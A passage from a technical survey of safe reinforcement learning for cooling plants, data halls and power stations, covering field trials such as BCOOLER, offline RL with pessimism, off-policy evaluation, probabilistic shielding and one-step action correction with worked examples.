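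Searching through many combinations adds to the risk. Suppose 20 of them would each bring the water slightly above the limit, and each has a 16% chance of passing because its predicted temperature is too low. If these errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes. Warmer water usually takes less power to produce, so the controller is likely to choose such a combination. Similar settings have similar errors, which makes the true chance lower, but a search for the permitted action that uses the least power still tends to select actions whose risks the model underestimates.

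A larger α makes the controller more cautious, but measuring how much more requires a record of actual violations. The result would apply only to the plant and period that the record covers.

### Limits on settings and limits on readings

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. A limit on an action might require a chiller's setpoint to be at most 5.6 °C. BCOOLER can guarantee that it meets the action limits because it never generates a combination that breaks one. The building's control system then runs its own safety checks and can change an action before it reaches the equipment.

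A limit on a reading might require the water in the supply pipe to stay at or below 7.2 °C. The water's temperature depends on the weather, the building's heat load and the condition of the chillers, as well as on the settings. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within their limits. They designed BCOOLER to satisfy the limits if its predictions are correct, with manual adjustments where necessary. They also say that a small amount of violation was acceptable, so the limits were not strictly hard.

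The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to decide how large the penalties should be. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods with model-predictive control on a simulated heat pump in a Brussels house. At the largest of 12 penalty weights, the three methods differed by at most 2% in energy use, while switching from a weighted penalty to a hard formulation changed energy use by 7% to 33%. As the weight increased, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold. Most designers still seem to pick the weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way.

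They could not impose a strictly hard limit either. The simulated house had no cooling and could start a test period outside its comfort range, so sometimes no action could satisfy the limit immediately. They approximated the hard limit with a very large penalty. When no action can satisfy its limits, BCOOLER hands control back to the existing controller.

The 15-minute horizon was also too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To protect the machines, the chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so before turning one off, a controller has to know whether the others can meet demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used rules based on engineering knowledge and past data, instead of the networks, to set the number of chillers. BCOOLER then optimised the other settings for that number.

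### The fallback controller

The sequence of operations ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator turned a switch to allow it. Control returned to the sequence of operations automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Trane or the research team could also return control to the sequence of operations if they were uncomfortable with BCOOLER's recommendations, and Trane then had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

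At these plants, the fallback was the sequence of operations, which sometimes broke the same limits as BCOOLER. This violates the assumption in many safety proofs that the fallback respects every limit. The fallback's advantage was that the operators knew its behaviour and had accepted it.

Handovers also have to work when the software or network fails. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier trial in a commercial test building in which controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. Constant communication is one of Google's eight mechanisms, but a plant that depends on it also needs local rules that keep working when the connection drops.

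### Savings and violations in the three-month tests

At each site, BCOOLER and the sequence of operations took control on alternate days for about three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

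BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with past years, because both controllers faced the same season and ageing equipment. Trane had tuned the sequence of operations before the tests, so savings might be larger at a typical plant. Rawat classifies the result as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. The towers used more power but supplied colder water for the chillers to reject heat into, and the chillers' power use fell by more than the towers' rose. The sequence of operations kept that water at a fixed temperature.

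BCOOLER stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the sequence of operations did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers violated them until Trane and the researchers revised the limits. The results suggest that BCOOLER was about as safe as normal operation at these plants, but they don't show that its probability of violating a limit was low. An average over three months also doesn't show how long or severe the individual violations were.

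The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to its maximum and there was less to optimise. A plant also has the least spare capacity to correct a mistake in those conditions. The tests ran mainly during the transition between warm and cool weather, so they provide little evidence about performance in a long heatwave.

### Models that ignored the actions

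Early versions of the networks often predicted from the sensor readings alone and ignored the settings. They had learned from less than a year of records in which the sequence of operations kept many settings constant, so a network could predict those records well without learning what the settings did. Lazic and colleagues' controller learned little from routine records for the same reason.

This flaw also disables the safety filter. If a network ignores the settings, it predicts the same water temperature for all 100,000 combinations, and the filter then passes either all of them or none. The ten networks may still agree closely, in which case σ is small and doesn't reveal the problem.

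Luo and colleagues detected the problem by varying one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers would expect. For instance, at a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, two chillers use more power than one, but at 2,800 kilowatts they use less. The team turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests, and the overall score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

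To improve the score, the researchers reduced the inputs from 176 readings to 50 and used separate inputs for different groups of predictions. They accepted slightly worse average predictions to get a model that responded correctly to the settings. They also trained only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, discarding the records from the sequence of operations even though these held about ten times as much data.

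BCOOLER had very little data to learn from. A day of control produces about 300 samples, and the building managers expected it to match the existing controller within a few weeks. Controlling the building on alternate days for three weeks would provide about 3,000 samples for networks with 62 inputs.

### The difficulty of writing limits down

Building managers can usually recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance as inequalities. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, combined through nested minima and maxima. Some of the six were sensor readings, and others were values that the managers had chosen and could change.

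Limits that are reasonable separately can together rule out every action. Suppose one rule allows the water setpoint to change by at most 0.5 °C per step, and another requires a setpoint of 7 °C or less whenever it is hotter than 30 °C outside. If the setpoint is 8 °C when the outdoor temperature passes 30 °C, the first rule requires at least 7.5 °C and the second at most 7 °C. Conflicts like this sometimes left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The team then had to trace the conflict and agree with Trane on which limit to change.

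A limit can also be too strict without causing an obvious failure. When Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the sequence of operations, they found that the sequence sometimes used settings that BCOOLER was not allowed to try. They and Trane relaxed some limits as a result.

Each correction of this kind requires care because it removes a protection. An over-strict limit is noticeable because it leaves the controller with no allowed actions or causes it to miss a saving, but a missing limit may go unnoticed until the controller finds an energy-saving setting that nobody thought to forbid. A learning controller also tries far more unusual combinations of settings than fixed rules do.

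A correct limit can fail if the data is wrong. The team found sensors that were stuck at one value, gave physically implausible readings, or used different units from the constants in the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, but the team found some only through close monitoring or after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

### How the plants changed

Cooling demand in a commercial building rises and falls with the number of people inside, whereas Luo and colleagues describe demand in Google's data centres as relatively stable. Demand also varies with the weather. When it is cold enough outside, some plants switch to a mode that cools their water without running the chillers' compressors, and different limits then apply.

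The equipment itself changes over months or years as mineral scale, dirt and biological growth build up on the heat exchangers and make the chillers less efficient. Networks trained on all past data average clean and dirty conditions, so as the dirt builds up they tend to overestimate how well the plant can cool. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once, which makes the recent data out of date.

Sensors also drift, and BCOOLER learned to compensate. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the 7.2 °C limit applied. A setpoint of 7.2 °C therefore produced water at 6.1 °C in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 8.3 °C, which still met the limit.

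This adaptation becomes a hazard once someone repairs the chiller's sensor, because the same setpoint of 8.3 °C would then produce water 1.1 °C above the limit. Daily retraining would not fix this quickly, because after 30 days of data a single new day makes up only about 3% of the training set. A maintenance team can avoid the problem by telling the controller's operators about every recalibration, so that the operators can return to the fallback and discard the outdated data.

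Software was another source of change. Engineers improved the program that turned BCOOLER's decisions into equipment commands several times during the tests.

Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of their eight safeguards helped, because so many things were changing at once. The safeguards include automatic model tests and rules for the number of chillers. To evaluate one, they would have had to run BCOOLER with and without it for long enough to cover a range of weather and loads. At three months per comparison, testing all eight at one site would take two years, and the plant would keep changing during that time. An owner who copies the design therefore has no evidence about which safeguards are safe to leave out.

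### Building trials in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Mulayim and colleagues spent a month testing a learning controller on a heat pump's thermostat in an occupied house in Indiana, also without a simulator. The controller first learned to imitate the existing thermostat control from a month of records, then updated its model and priorities daily from new data.

The learning controller saved 20.9% of the heating energy, compared with 18.1% for a model-predictive controller that had run in the same house two years earlier. The uncertainty was large (2.6% to 38.3% for the learning controller), so the difference is not statistically significant. Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under ordinary control and an average preference of 19.5 °C. After adjustment for indoor temperature, the learning controller saved 8.0% and the model-predictive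 controller saved 11.3%.

The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first was on the second day, after the controller had started with almost no weight on temperature and let the house cool. It corrected this quickly, but only after the occupants had gotten cold. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they wanted at that time, which again shows how hard it is to specify a limit.

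The controller's model also wrongly treated sunshine as a cooling effect. The thermostat settings in its original records were mostly constant, and the controller did not deliberately explore during the trial. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the learning controller would take about two days of control work in another house, compared with five for model-predictive control, plus about four days of installation for either.

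*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach, used in a hotel. Since September 2026, the controller has run on 104 cooling units in shadow mode, where it recommends valve positions but the building does not carry them out. This removes the risk to guests, but it cannot show how the building would have responded if the valves had followed the recommendations.

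Ali and colleagues trained the first version of their controller in a simulator built from building records, which predicted each unit's response by looking up similar moments in the past. For 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions in the simulator, although they rose together in the original data. For some units, the simulator also reproduced the old controller's tendency to open the valve when the room was hot, instead of the valve's cooling effect. Ali and colleagues dropped the simulator, and the second version learns each night from recorded operation, a form of offline reinforcement learning.

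Fixed rules constrain the learned part. A valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so closing it from half open would take at least 25 minutes. If a unit's measured violation rate reaches 60%, the unit automatically returns to shadow mode. That threshold would catch a controller that fails badly, but it is far too loose for a hard limit.

A stronger guarantee is possible with an accurate model. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller in a simulated home and then certified that it satisfies its constraints, with a margin of 2.003 °C. The certificate uses a bound on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. It would apply to a real home only to the extent that the home behaves like the simulated one.

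AI control of buildings has become a large business. According to BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste*, Trane bought BrainBox AI, which makes software that manages building temperatures, at the start of 2025. The two companies' network now covers more than 68,000 buildings. BrainBox AI says its software cuts utility costs by up to 25%, but the article gives no figures on how often the software breaks a temperature limit.

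At that scale, nobody can spend months agreeing on limits for each building as Luo and colleagues did. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for controllers that adapt to buildings they were not trained on. Entrants receive six simulated buildings for training, and the organisers score their controllers on six others in different climates. The controller gets each new building's floor plan and equipment list, but no records of its past operation. The score penalises discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, so a controller can allow some discomfort to reduce the other two. The organisers plan to hold live trials at four sites after the final deadline in January 2027. Entrants will not directly control any equipment in these trials.

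## Learning only from plant records

Ali and colleagues' second hotel controller learned from records of past operation, without trying new valve positions. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, removes the danger of exploration, since a policy cannot overheat a server while it learns from stored data. The policy can still cause harm once it takes control, because its actions may have effects that aren't in the records.

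### Why untried actions look attractive

The records are a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the next state. Most methods use them to estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected total of discounted rewards after taking action a in state s and following the new policy π from then on. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). If the old controller never took the action π(s′) in state s′, the records contain no measurement to correct an error in Q(s′, π(s′)), and training spreads that error to the values of earlier states.

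Suppose a pump sends water at 20 °C through a server loop, and the returning water must not exceed 35 °C. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, model the Frontier supercomputer's cooling with a heat balance in which the water's temperature rise is proportional to the heat load and inversely proportional to the flow. If the rise is 6 °C at full flow, and a learner fits a straight line to records at 60% and 80% flow, it predicts these return temperatures:

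| Flow | In the records | Straight-line prediction | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | yes | 27.5 °C | 27.5 °C |
| 60% | yes | 30.0 °C | 30.0 °C |
| 40% | no | 32.5 °C | 35.0 °C |
| 20% | no | 35.0 °C | 50.0 °C |

Pump power varies roughly with the cube of the flow, so 20% flow needs about a twenty-seventh of the power that 60% does. Of the settings that appear to stay within the limit, 20% flow uses the least power, and it would return water at 50 °C.

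An action can also look good by chance. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that this happens even in a bandit problem. Suppose the records cover 400 days of a setting that truly saves 3% of energy, and four days of each of 20 settings that save nothing. If daily savings have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, at least one of the useless settings will have a higher recorded average than the good one about three times in four.

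### Pessimism and staying close to the records

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common remedies: deliberately underestimating values and keeping the new policy close to the recorded behaviour.

Jin and colleagues' pessimistic method subtracts a penalty Γ that is larger where the data are sparse:

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Ê[V̂(s′)] − Γ(s, a).

Here V̂(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Algorithms that explore often add a term like Γ to favor uncertain actions, and pessimism reverses its sign. In the example, subtracting two standard errors from each average cuts the chance of picking a useless setting from about 75% to 1%.

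To see why this works in general, let ι(s, a) be the correct one-step value minus the estimate. If the learned policy π̂ always takes the action with the highest estimate, its loss compared with the best policy π* is at most

−Σ E[ι along π̂'s path] + Σ E[ι along π*'s path].

The first sum is dangerous because π̂ tends to choose overestimated actions, where ι is negative. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ, and the loss is at most the sum of 2Γ along the best policy's path. The records therefore need to cover good behaviour well, but they don't need to cover every alternative.

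This result concerns reward. To protect a temperature limit, a method has to be pessimistic in the other direction and overestimate the temperature.

The other remedy appears in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), combined with a cost budget:

maximise E[V_r] subject to E[V_c] ≤ κ and D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε.

V_r and V_c are the policy's total reward and cost, π_β is the policy that produced the records, and D measures how much the two policies' actions differ. A small ε limits how much the policy can improve on π_β, but even small differences in action can lead to states the records don't cover. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of departing from the recorded action at each step, it will depart at least once on 94% of days with 288 steps.

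### Physical structure in a cooling model

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. The rooms run a video-sharing website, and one has 11 air-cooling units and the other has 10. The policy sets each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes.

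The team had 20 months of records from Room A (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months from Room B (about 140,000). The PID controllers' setpoints had rarely changed, so the records covered only a narrow range of actions. Lazic and colleagues found the same weakness in Google's routine data.

To get more from these records, the team built physical structure into a neural network that predicts how the room changes. A graph connects each temperature sensor to nearby sensors and to the cooling units that affect it. This made predictions more accurate, especially several steps ahead.

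The other structure is time-reversal symmetry. The network first converts the readings and actions into a compact internal description, with z for the state and u for the action. One part, f, predicts the change in z over the next step, and another, g, starts from the result and predicts the change back. Training penalises any disagreement between them:

‖f(z, u) + g(z + f(z, u), u)‖².

For instance, if f predicts a change of +0.3 and g predicts −0.1 on the way back, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. The penalty requires only that the two predictions agree, not that the physical process can reverse itself, which the mixing of hot and cold air cannot. It gives the network an extra check on states and actions with no measured outcome.

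### How the policy treats the temperature limit

The operators' limit for air in the cold aisles was 25 °C. The reward includes it as a penalty:

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σ ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σ ln(1 + exp(L − ρ)).

In this formula, f is a unit's fan speed, o its valve opening, L the temperature of the air leaving it and ρ the threshold for that temperature. T is a cold-aisle temperature reading, and the β weights put the four terms on a similar scale. One sensor's penalty, before weighting, is 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. The penalty rises smoothly through the limit, so a large enough energy saving can outweigh the penalty for a violation.

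The policy then maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − symmetry penalty,

averaged over the records, where a is the recorded action. The middle term pulls the policy towards the old controller without setting a maximum distance. If λQ rises by k for each unit by which a fan slows, and the symmetry penalty doesn't change, the best speed is k/2 below the recorded one. The team tuned λ over a fourfold range, which in this simple case allows a fourfold difference in how far the policy departs from the records. Raising it moderately saved more energy.

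In operation, the software averages each action with the previous four. This prevents abrupt changes, but if the policy suddenly switches to full cooling, the units receive only a fifth of the increase at once and the full increase 20 minutes later.

### The 2024 field tests

Zhan and colleagues ran the policy for over 2,000 hours between January and December 2024. The operators first let it control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

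| Controller | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID only | 5–6 May | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Learned, 4 units | 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Learned, 6 units | 23–29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Learned, all units | A: 11–12 November; B: 30 October–1 November | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The reported saving of 14–21% is the reduction in this ratio. It covers the air-cooling units but not the chillers and cooling towers that supply their water. In Room A's last test, the policy saved about 5.6 kilowatts, while the room's servers used 578 kilowatts. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. Chilled-water pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the policy took over, which suggests that any such shift was small.

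The May results are the most convincing, because the PID tests took place just before them at similar server loads. The full-control tests came about six months after the PID tests in the table. In a separate comparison in Room B, the policy controlled four units for two weeks, and then the units returned to PID control for two weeks. They used less energy under the policy at every server load.

The team observed no temperature violations. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one show with 95% confidence only that there are fewer than about 13 a year. There is less evidence for full control, since the two full-control tests in the table lasted about 79 hours in total. In the earlier tests, PID controllers still ran four to seven units in each room and could compensate for some mistakes. The PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C in the two-week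 comparison, so the limit may not have been hard to meet.

Zhan and colleagues compared their method with other algorithms on a testbed of 22 servers and one cooling unit, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Their method kept the temperature within the limit throughout six-hour runs at three server loads. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, controlled temperature poorly. Its pessimism applies to the total reward, in which saved energy can offset a temperature violation. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety in some conditions, and propose stricter treatment of constraints as future work.

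Even so, such field evidence is rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviews 28 studies of data centre control, only five of which had reached physical hardware or a production site.

### Combustion in coal-fired power plants

An earlier project with the same lead researcher handled limits more explicitly. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a system that recommends settings for coal mills, air valves and other equipment in coal-fired power plants. They trained it on one to two years of records for each plant and left out older data because the equipment had changed.

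The model is a constrained Markov decision process. The reward gives 80% of its weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. Violations of limits on quantities such as pressure, temperature and electrical load add to a single weighted cost. One network, Q_c, estimates the expected future cost, and training adjusts a multiplier λ to keep it below a budget l:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[Q_c] − l)),

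where η is the step size. The policy maximises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, so λ rises while the estimated cost is over budget and falls when it is under. This is a budget on expected cost, the weakest of the three kinds of constraint, and all the limits share it.

The team also trained a simulator on the records to supply extra examples. They discarded an example if small changes to its inputs altered the prediction too much. If an example passed that test but its similarity to the records, p, was below a threshold l_p, they divided its reward by 1 + κ(l_p − p), where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5 and p 0.2 below the threshold, the reward halves. The method leaves the example's predicted cost unchanged, so its estimates are pessimistic about efficiency but not about safety.

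Human operators read the recommendations on a screen and changed the settings themselves. The tests at Langfang power station in July 2020 lasted between one and just over two hours:

| Date | Load | Largest gain in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 250 MW | 0.56 points |
| 18 July | 200 MW | 0.65 points |
| 22 July | 300 MW | 0.51 points |

In three tests at Nanning power station, efficiency rose by 0.31 to 0.52 points. The team estimates that a gain of half a point at a 600-megawatt unit saves over 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But the test results compare the best efficiency during a short test with the starting value, so they include any favourable fluctuation. No unit ran under ordinary control at the same time for comparison. The team reports safe operation at all four plants that installed the system, but the operators could reject any recommendation, so this is little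 evidence of how the policy would behave alone.

### Evaluating a policy before use

Neither system has a proven bound on its violation probability once it is in control. An owner would therefore want to test the policy on the records first. The standard statistical method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded sequences that the new policy would be likely to produce. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, use the estimate

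Σ ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ rₜ₊₁, with ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ),

where μ is the recorded policy and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. On average, the estimate equals the new policy's true total reward, provided that μ sometimes takes every action that π might take. Replacing rewards with costs gives an estimate of violations.

A PID controller generally fails this condition because it always takes the same action given the same situation and stored past errors. Random variation in the records helps, but long matches with a new policy are still rare. Suppose the old controller chose a low or high fan speed at random every five minutes, and the new policy always chooses low. On average, only one hour in 4,096 of the records matches the new policy at all 12 steps. A year contains about two such hours and almost certainly no matching day.

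Testing on the plant is also slow. A million five-minute steps take nine and a half years. Chen and colleagues speed up live evaluation by collecting data with a different policy, chosen to give less variable estimates. They limit its expected cost to 1 + ε times that of the policy being evaluated, so if the evaluated policy is dangerous, the data-collecting policy may be too.

*Hi-CoLA* (2026), a paper on controlling bus services with flexible routes, calculates a lower bound on a policy's performance from operating records and recommends deploying the policy only if the bound exceeds a baseline. This test would not necessarily protect a temperature limit, because a policy can perform better on average while violating the limit more often.

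Zhan and colleagues chose their cooling policy by running a series of offline tests and inspecting its recommendations before the units carried them out. They then gradually gave it control, starting with four units and expanding to all of them. This limits the damage from an early mistake, but the first hour of full control is still a test on the real plant.

### When demand leaves the recorded range

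In the pump example, a policy might learn that 45% flow is safe because the water returns at 33.3 °C. If the heat load then rises by a quarter, the same flow returns water at 36.7 °C, above the limit. Staying close to recorded behaviour does not help if the old controller never ran at that load, since the records contain no action to copy for it.

Jin and colleagues' proof assumes that the records come from the same process that the policy will control. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) warns that value estimates can be very inaccurate once a policy enters unfamiliar states, and that this is more likely when a single old policy produced all the records. Most plants have records of that kind. At Frontier, for example, the pumps ran at about 200 kg/s in winter and 350–400 kg/s in summer, with little adjustment for the actual heat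 load.

Physical equations can extend a model beyond such records. In the example, a learner given the heat balance could estimate the equation's one unknown constant at 60% flow and correctly predict 50 °C at 20% flow. Jadhav and Liu recommend physics-based models for this reason, although their savings estimates for Frontier come from a model, not from trying new settings on the real system. Zhan and colleagues' symmetry penalty is a weaker kind of physical knowledge, because it doesn't specify how much heat the air can carry.

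Their policy did respond well when the load on one rack in Room B dropped sharply and then recovered. It adjusted its unit promptly, while a neighbouring PID controller kept its fan speed constant. But one rack is a small part of a room, so this did not test the policy on total demand beyond the recorded range.

Both of Zhan's teams recommend retraining every few months, while BCOOLER retrains daily. Retraining every few months is frequent enough for slow wear but not for a sudden rise in demand. An owner could switch to a fallback controller when current conditions become less similar to the records, monitoring similarity as DeepThermal does for its simulated examples.

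### What later methods can guarantee

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate from records which actions are safe enough to allow. For each state and action, they put a margin around every estimated transition probability:

η = √(ln(2/δ_T)/2N),

where N is the number of records of that state and action, and δ_T is the chance that the margin is too narrow. They then assume the worst transition probabilities within these margins. An action passes if, after taking it, the safest possible behaviour would reach a target state without entering an unsafe one with probability above 1 − θ. Where records are scarce, the method keeps the old policy's action probabilities, after removing any actions that fail this test.

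With a chosen probability, such as 90%, every action the method allows passes the same test on the real system. The proof requires a finite set of states, a list of the unsafe ones, knowledge of which transitions are possible, and at least one acceptable action in every state. It also requires a lot of data. If a model has 10,000 possible transitions and the overall confidence is 90%, a margin of 0.01 requires about 61,000 records of each state-action pair. Room A's entire dataset would be enough for fewer than three pairs.

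Risk can also build up over time, because the test judges each step separately. An action with just under a 1% chance of an immediate violation passes at θ = 0.01 if the system can otherwise continue safely. A policy that takes such an action 100 times has about a 63% chance of a violation. The experiments used small artificial problems such as a frozen lake and a Pac-Man maze.

Other work certifies the training data. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select recorded episodes that appear safe and train a policy to imitate them. Using labels on 200 randomly chosen episodes, the method either certifies with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of the selected episodes exceed their cost budget, or issues no certificate. The certificate does not cover the behaviour of the trained policies, which met their average-cost budgets on 12 of 15 benchmark tasks.

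*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents PLS, a method meant to cover everything from training to operation. PLS first uses records to train a policy that takes a target reward and a target cost as extra inputs. The policy often misses these targets, so PLS then tries different pairs of targets on the real system and learns the actual reward and cost of each. It starts from a pair known to be safe and expands outward with Gaussian processes, much as SafeOpt does.

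They prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair PLS tries keeps the expected cost within budget. This requires the following:

- at least one pair of targets is known to be safe
- the expected cost changes smoothly with the targets, at a rate no greater than a known bound
- the Gaussian process describes the cost correctly

A separate theorem, which justifies using Gaussian processes, also assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic and that the records include results near the chosen targets. With 100 candidate pairs and Δ = 0.05, the confidence bounds start at about four standard deviations, far narrower than the 171 in the SafeOpt example. This is largely because the formula assumes that the Gaussian process is correct instead of using a bound on the function's norm.

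In simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 20 per episode, PLS stayed within the budget on all nine tasks, while each of six other offline methods exceeded it on at least one. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may still occur in practice because an accurate Gaussian process is not always available.

The guarantee also applies to expected cost, so using it for a hard limit would require a very small budget, such as 0.01 violations a day. PLS would need long trials of each pair to check such a budget, because a policy that breaks the limit on one day in ten would still have a 35% chance of completing a ten-day trial without a violation.

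## Correcting unsafe actions in data hall cooling

A policy trained on good records can still propose an unsafe action once it controls the plant. Action correction checks each proposed action before the plant carries it out. A model predicts the result, and if the prediction breaks a limit, the software substitutes the nearest action predicted to stay within that limit. This works with any kind of policy, and the policy can keep learning while its actions are checked.

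### Deriving the correction

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues reduce the correction to a few lines of arithmetic, with data centre cooling as one intended use. Their model predicts a temperature one step ahead as

T′ = T + gᵀa,

where T is the present temperature, a is the list of control changes, and g holds the temperature's sensitivity to each of them. A small neural network computes g from the plant's present state, so the prediction is linear in the action even though the sensitivities vary between states.

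If p is the policy's proposal and C is the limit, the corrected action solves

minimise ½‖a − p‖² subject to T + gᵀa ≤ C.

The usual method adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which gives ½‖a − p‖² + λ(T + gᵀa − C). Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = p − λg. If the proposal would break the limit, the nearest safe action lies exactly on it, so T + gᵀ(p − λg) = C. Solving for λ, and using zero when the proposal is already safe, gives

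λ = max(0, (T + gᵀp − C)/gᵀg) and a = p − λg.

Suppose the air is at 26.4 °C, the limit is 27 °C, and each degree added to the supply-air setpoint warms the air by 0.5 °C within one step. The model is then T′ = 26.4 + 0.5a, so a proposal of a = 2 would bring the air to 27.4 °C. The multiplier is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, so the corrected action is 2 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, which brings the air to the 27 °C limit.

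With several controls, the "nearest" action depends on the units. Suppose the policy also proposes slowing the fans by 10 percentage points, which would add another 0.25 °C. If the software measures fan speed in units of 10 points, the correction roughly halves both changes, to 0.96 °C for the setpoint and 4.8 points for the fans. If it uses single points, the correction cuts the setpoint change to 0.70 °C and leaves the fan change at 9.9 points. Both corrections satisfy the limit, but they use different amounts of energy.

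A corrected action brings the predicted temperature exactly to the limit, so the air exceeds the limit if the prediction is too low. If the true sensitivity is 0.6 instead of 0.5, an action of 1.2 brings the air to 27.12 °C. Setting C to 26.8 °C would reduce the action to 0.8 and keep the air at 26.88 °C despite the error.

### The claim of no violations

Dalal and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball must follow a moving target inside a box, and in the other two, a spaceship must reach a target without touching the walls. They chose the ball because its motion follows the same type of equation as heat transfer, and the spaceship because its motion resembles that of pumped water.

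After each training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and counted the violations. With the correction, there were none in ten runs of every task. They also tried replacing the correction with a penalty for coming near a wall. They tested six widths for the penalty zone, and at every width many episodes still ended in a violation. The corrected learner also learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, it was the only one to learn a good policy, because the others kept crashing before they found the target.

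The result depends on several conditions:

- The constrained quantity responds to an action within one or a few steps.
- Some available action always satisfies the predicted limits.
- At most one limit forces a correction at a time.
- The correction starts early enough to allow for inertia. In the box, which is 1 unit wide, it started 0.1 units from each wall.
- The data used to fit the model contain varied actions.

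To meet the last condition, the team fitted the model for each task to 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode early if the object hit a limit. The count of zero violations therefore excludes any during data collection. On a real plant, a fallback controller would have to prevent such violations.

They also found that prediction error is a poor guide to safety. Models trained on episodes that each repeated one random action predicted more accurately than models trained on episodes where the action changed at every step, but were worse at correcting unsafe actions. BCOOLER's developers made a similar trade-off.

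The formula assumes a single active limit, which is questionable in a data hall with dozens of temperature sensors. If two aisles are about to overheat and each depends on its own air handler, the formula corrects only the one with the larger λ, and the other overheats. A general optimisation solver can handle several limits together but needs more computation. Merging the limits into one function is another option, but Kirschner and colleagues suspected that this had contributed to a trip of the proton accelerator.

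### Barrier functions for limits that must keep holding

A one-step check can allow an action that is safe now but makes a later violation unavoidable. A control barrier function prevents this by restricting how quickly the plant may use up its margin. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let h(x) be a measure of margin that is at least zero in safe states, and let the plant follow dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the action. Then h is a control barrier function if every state has an available action that satisfies

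∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

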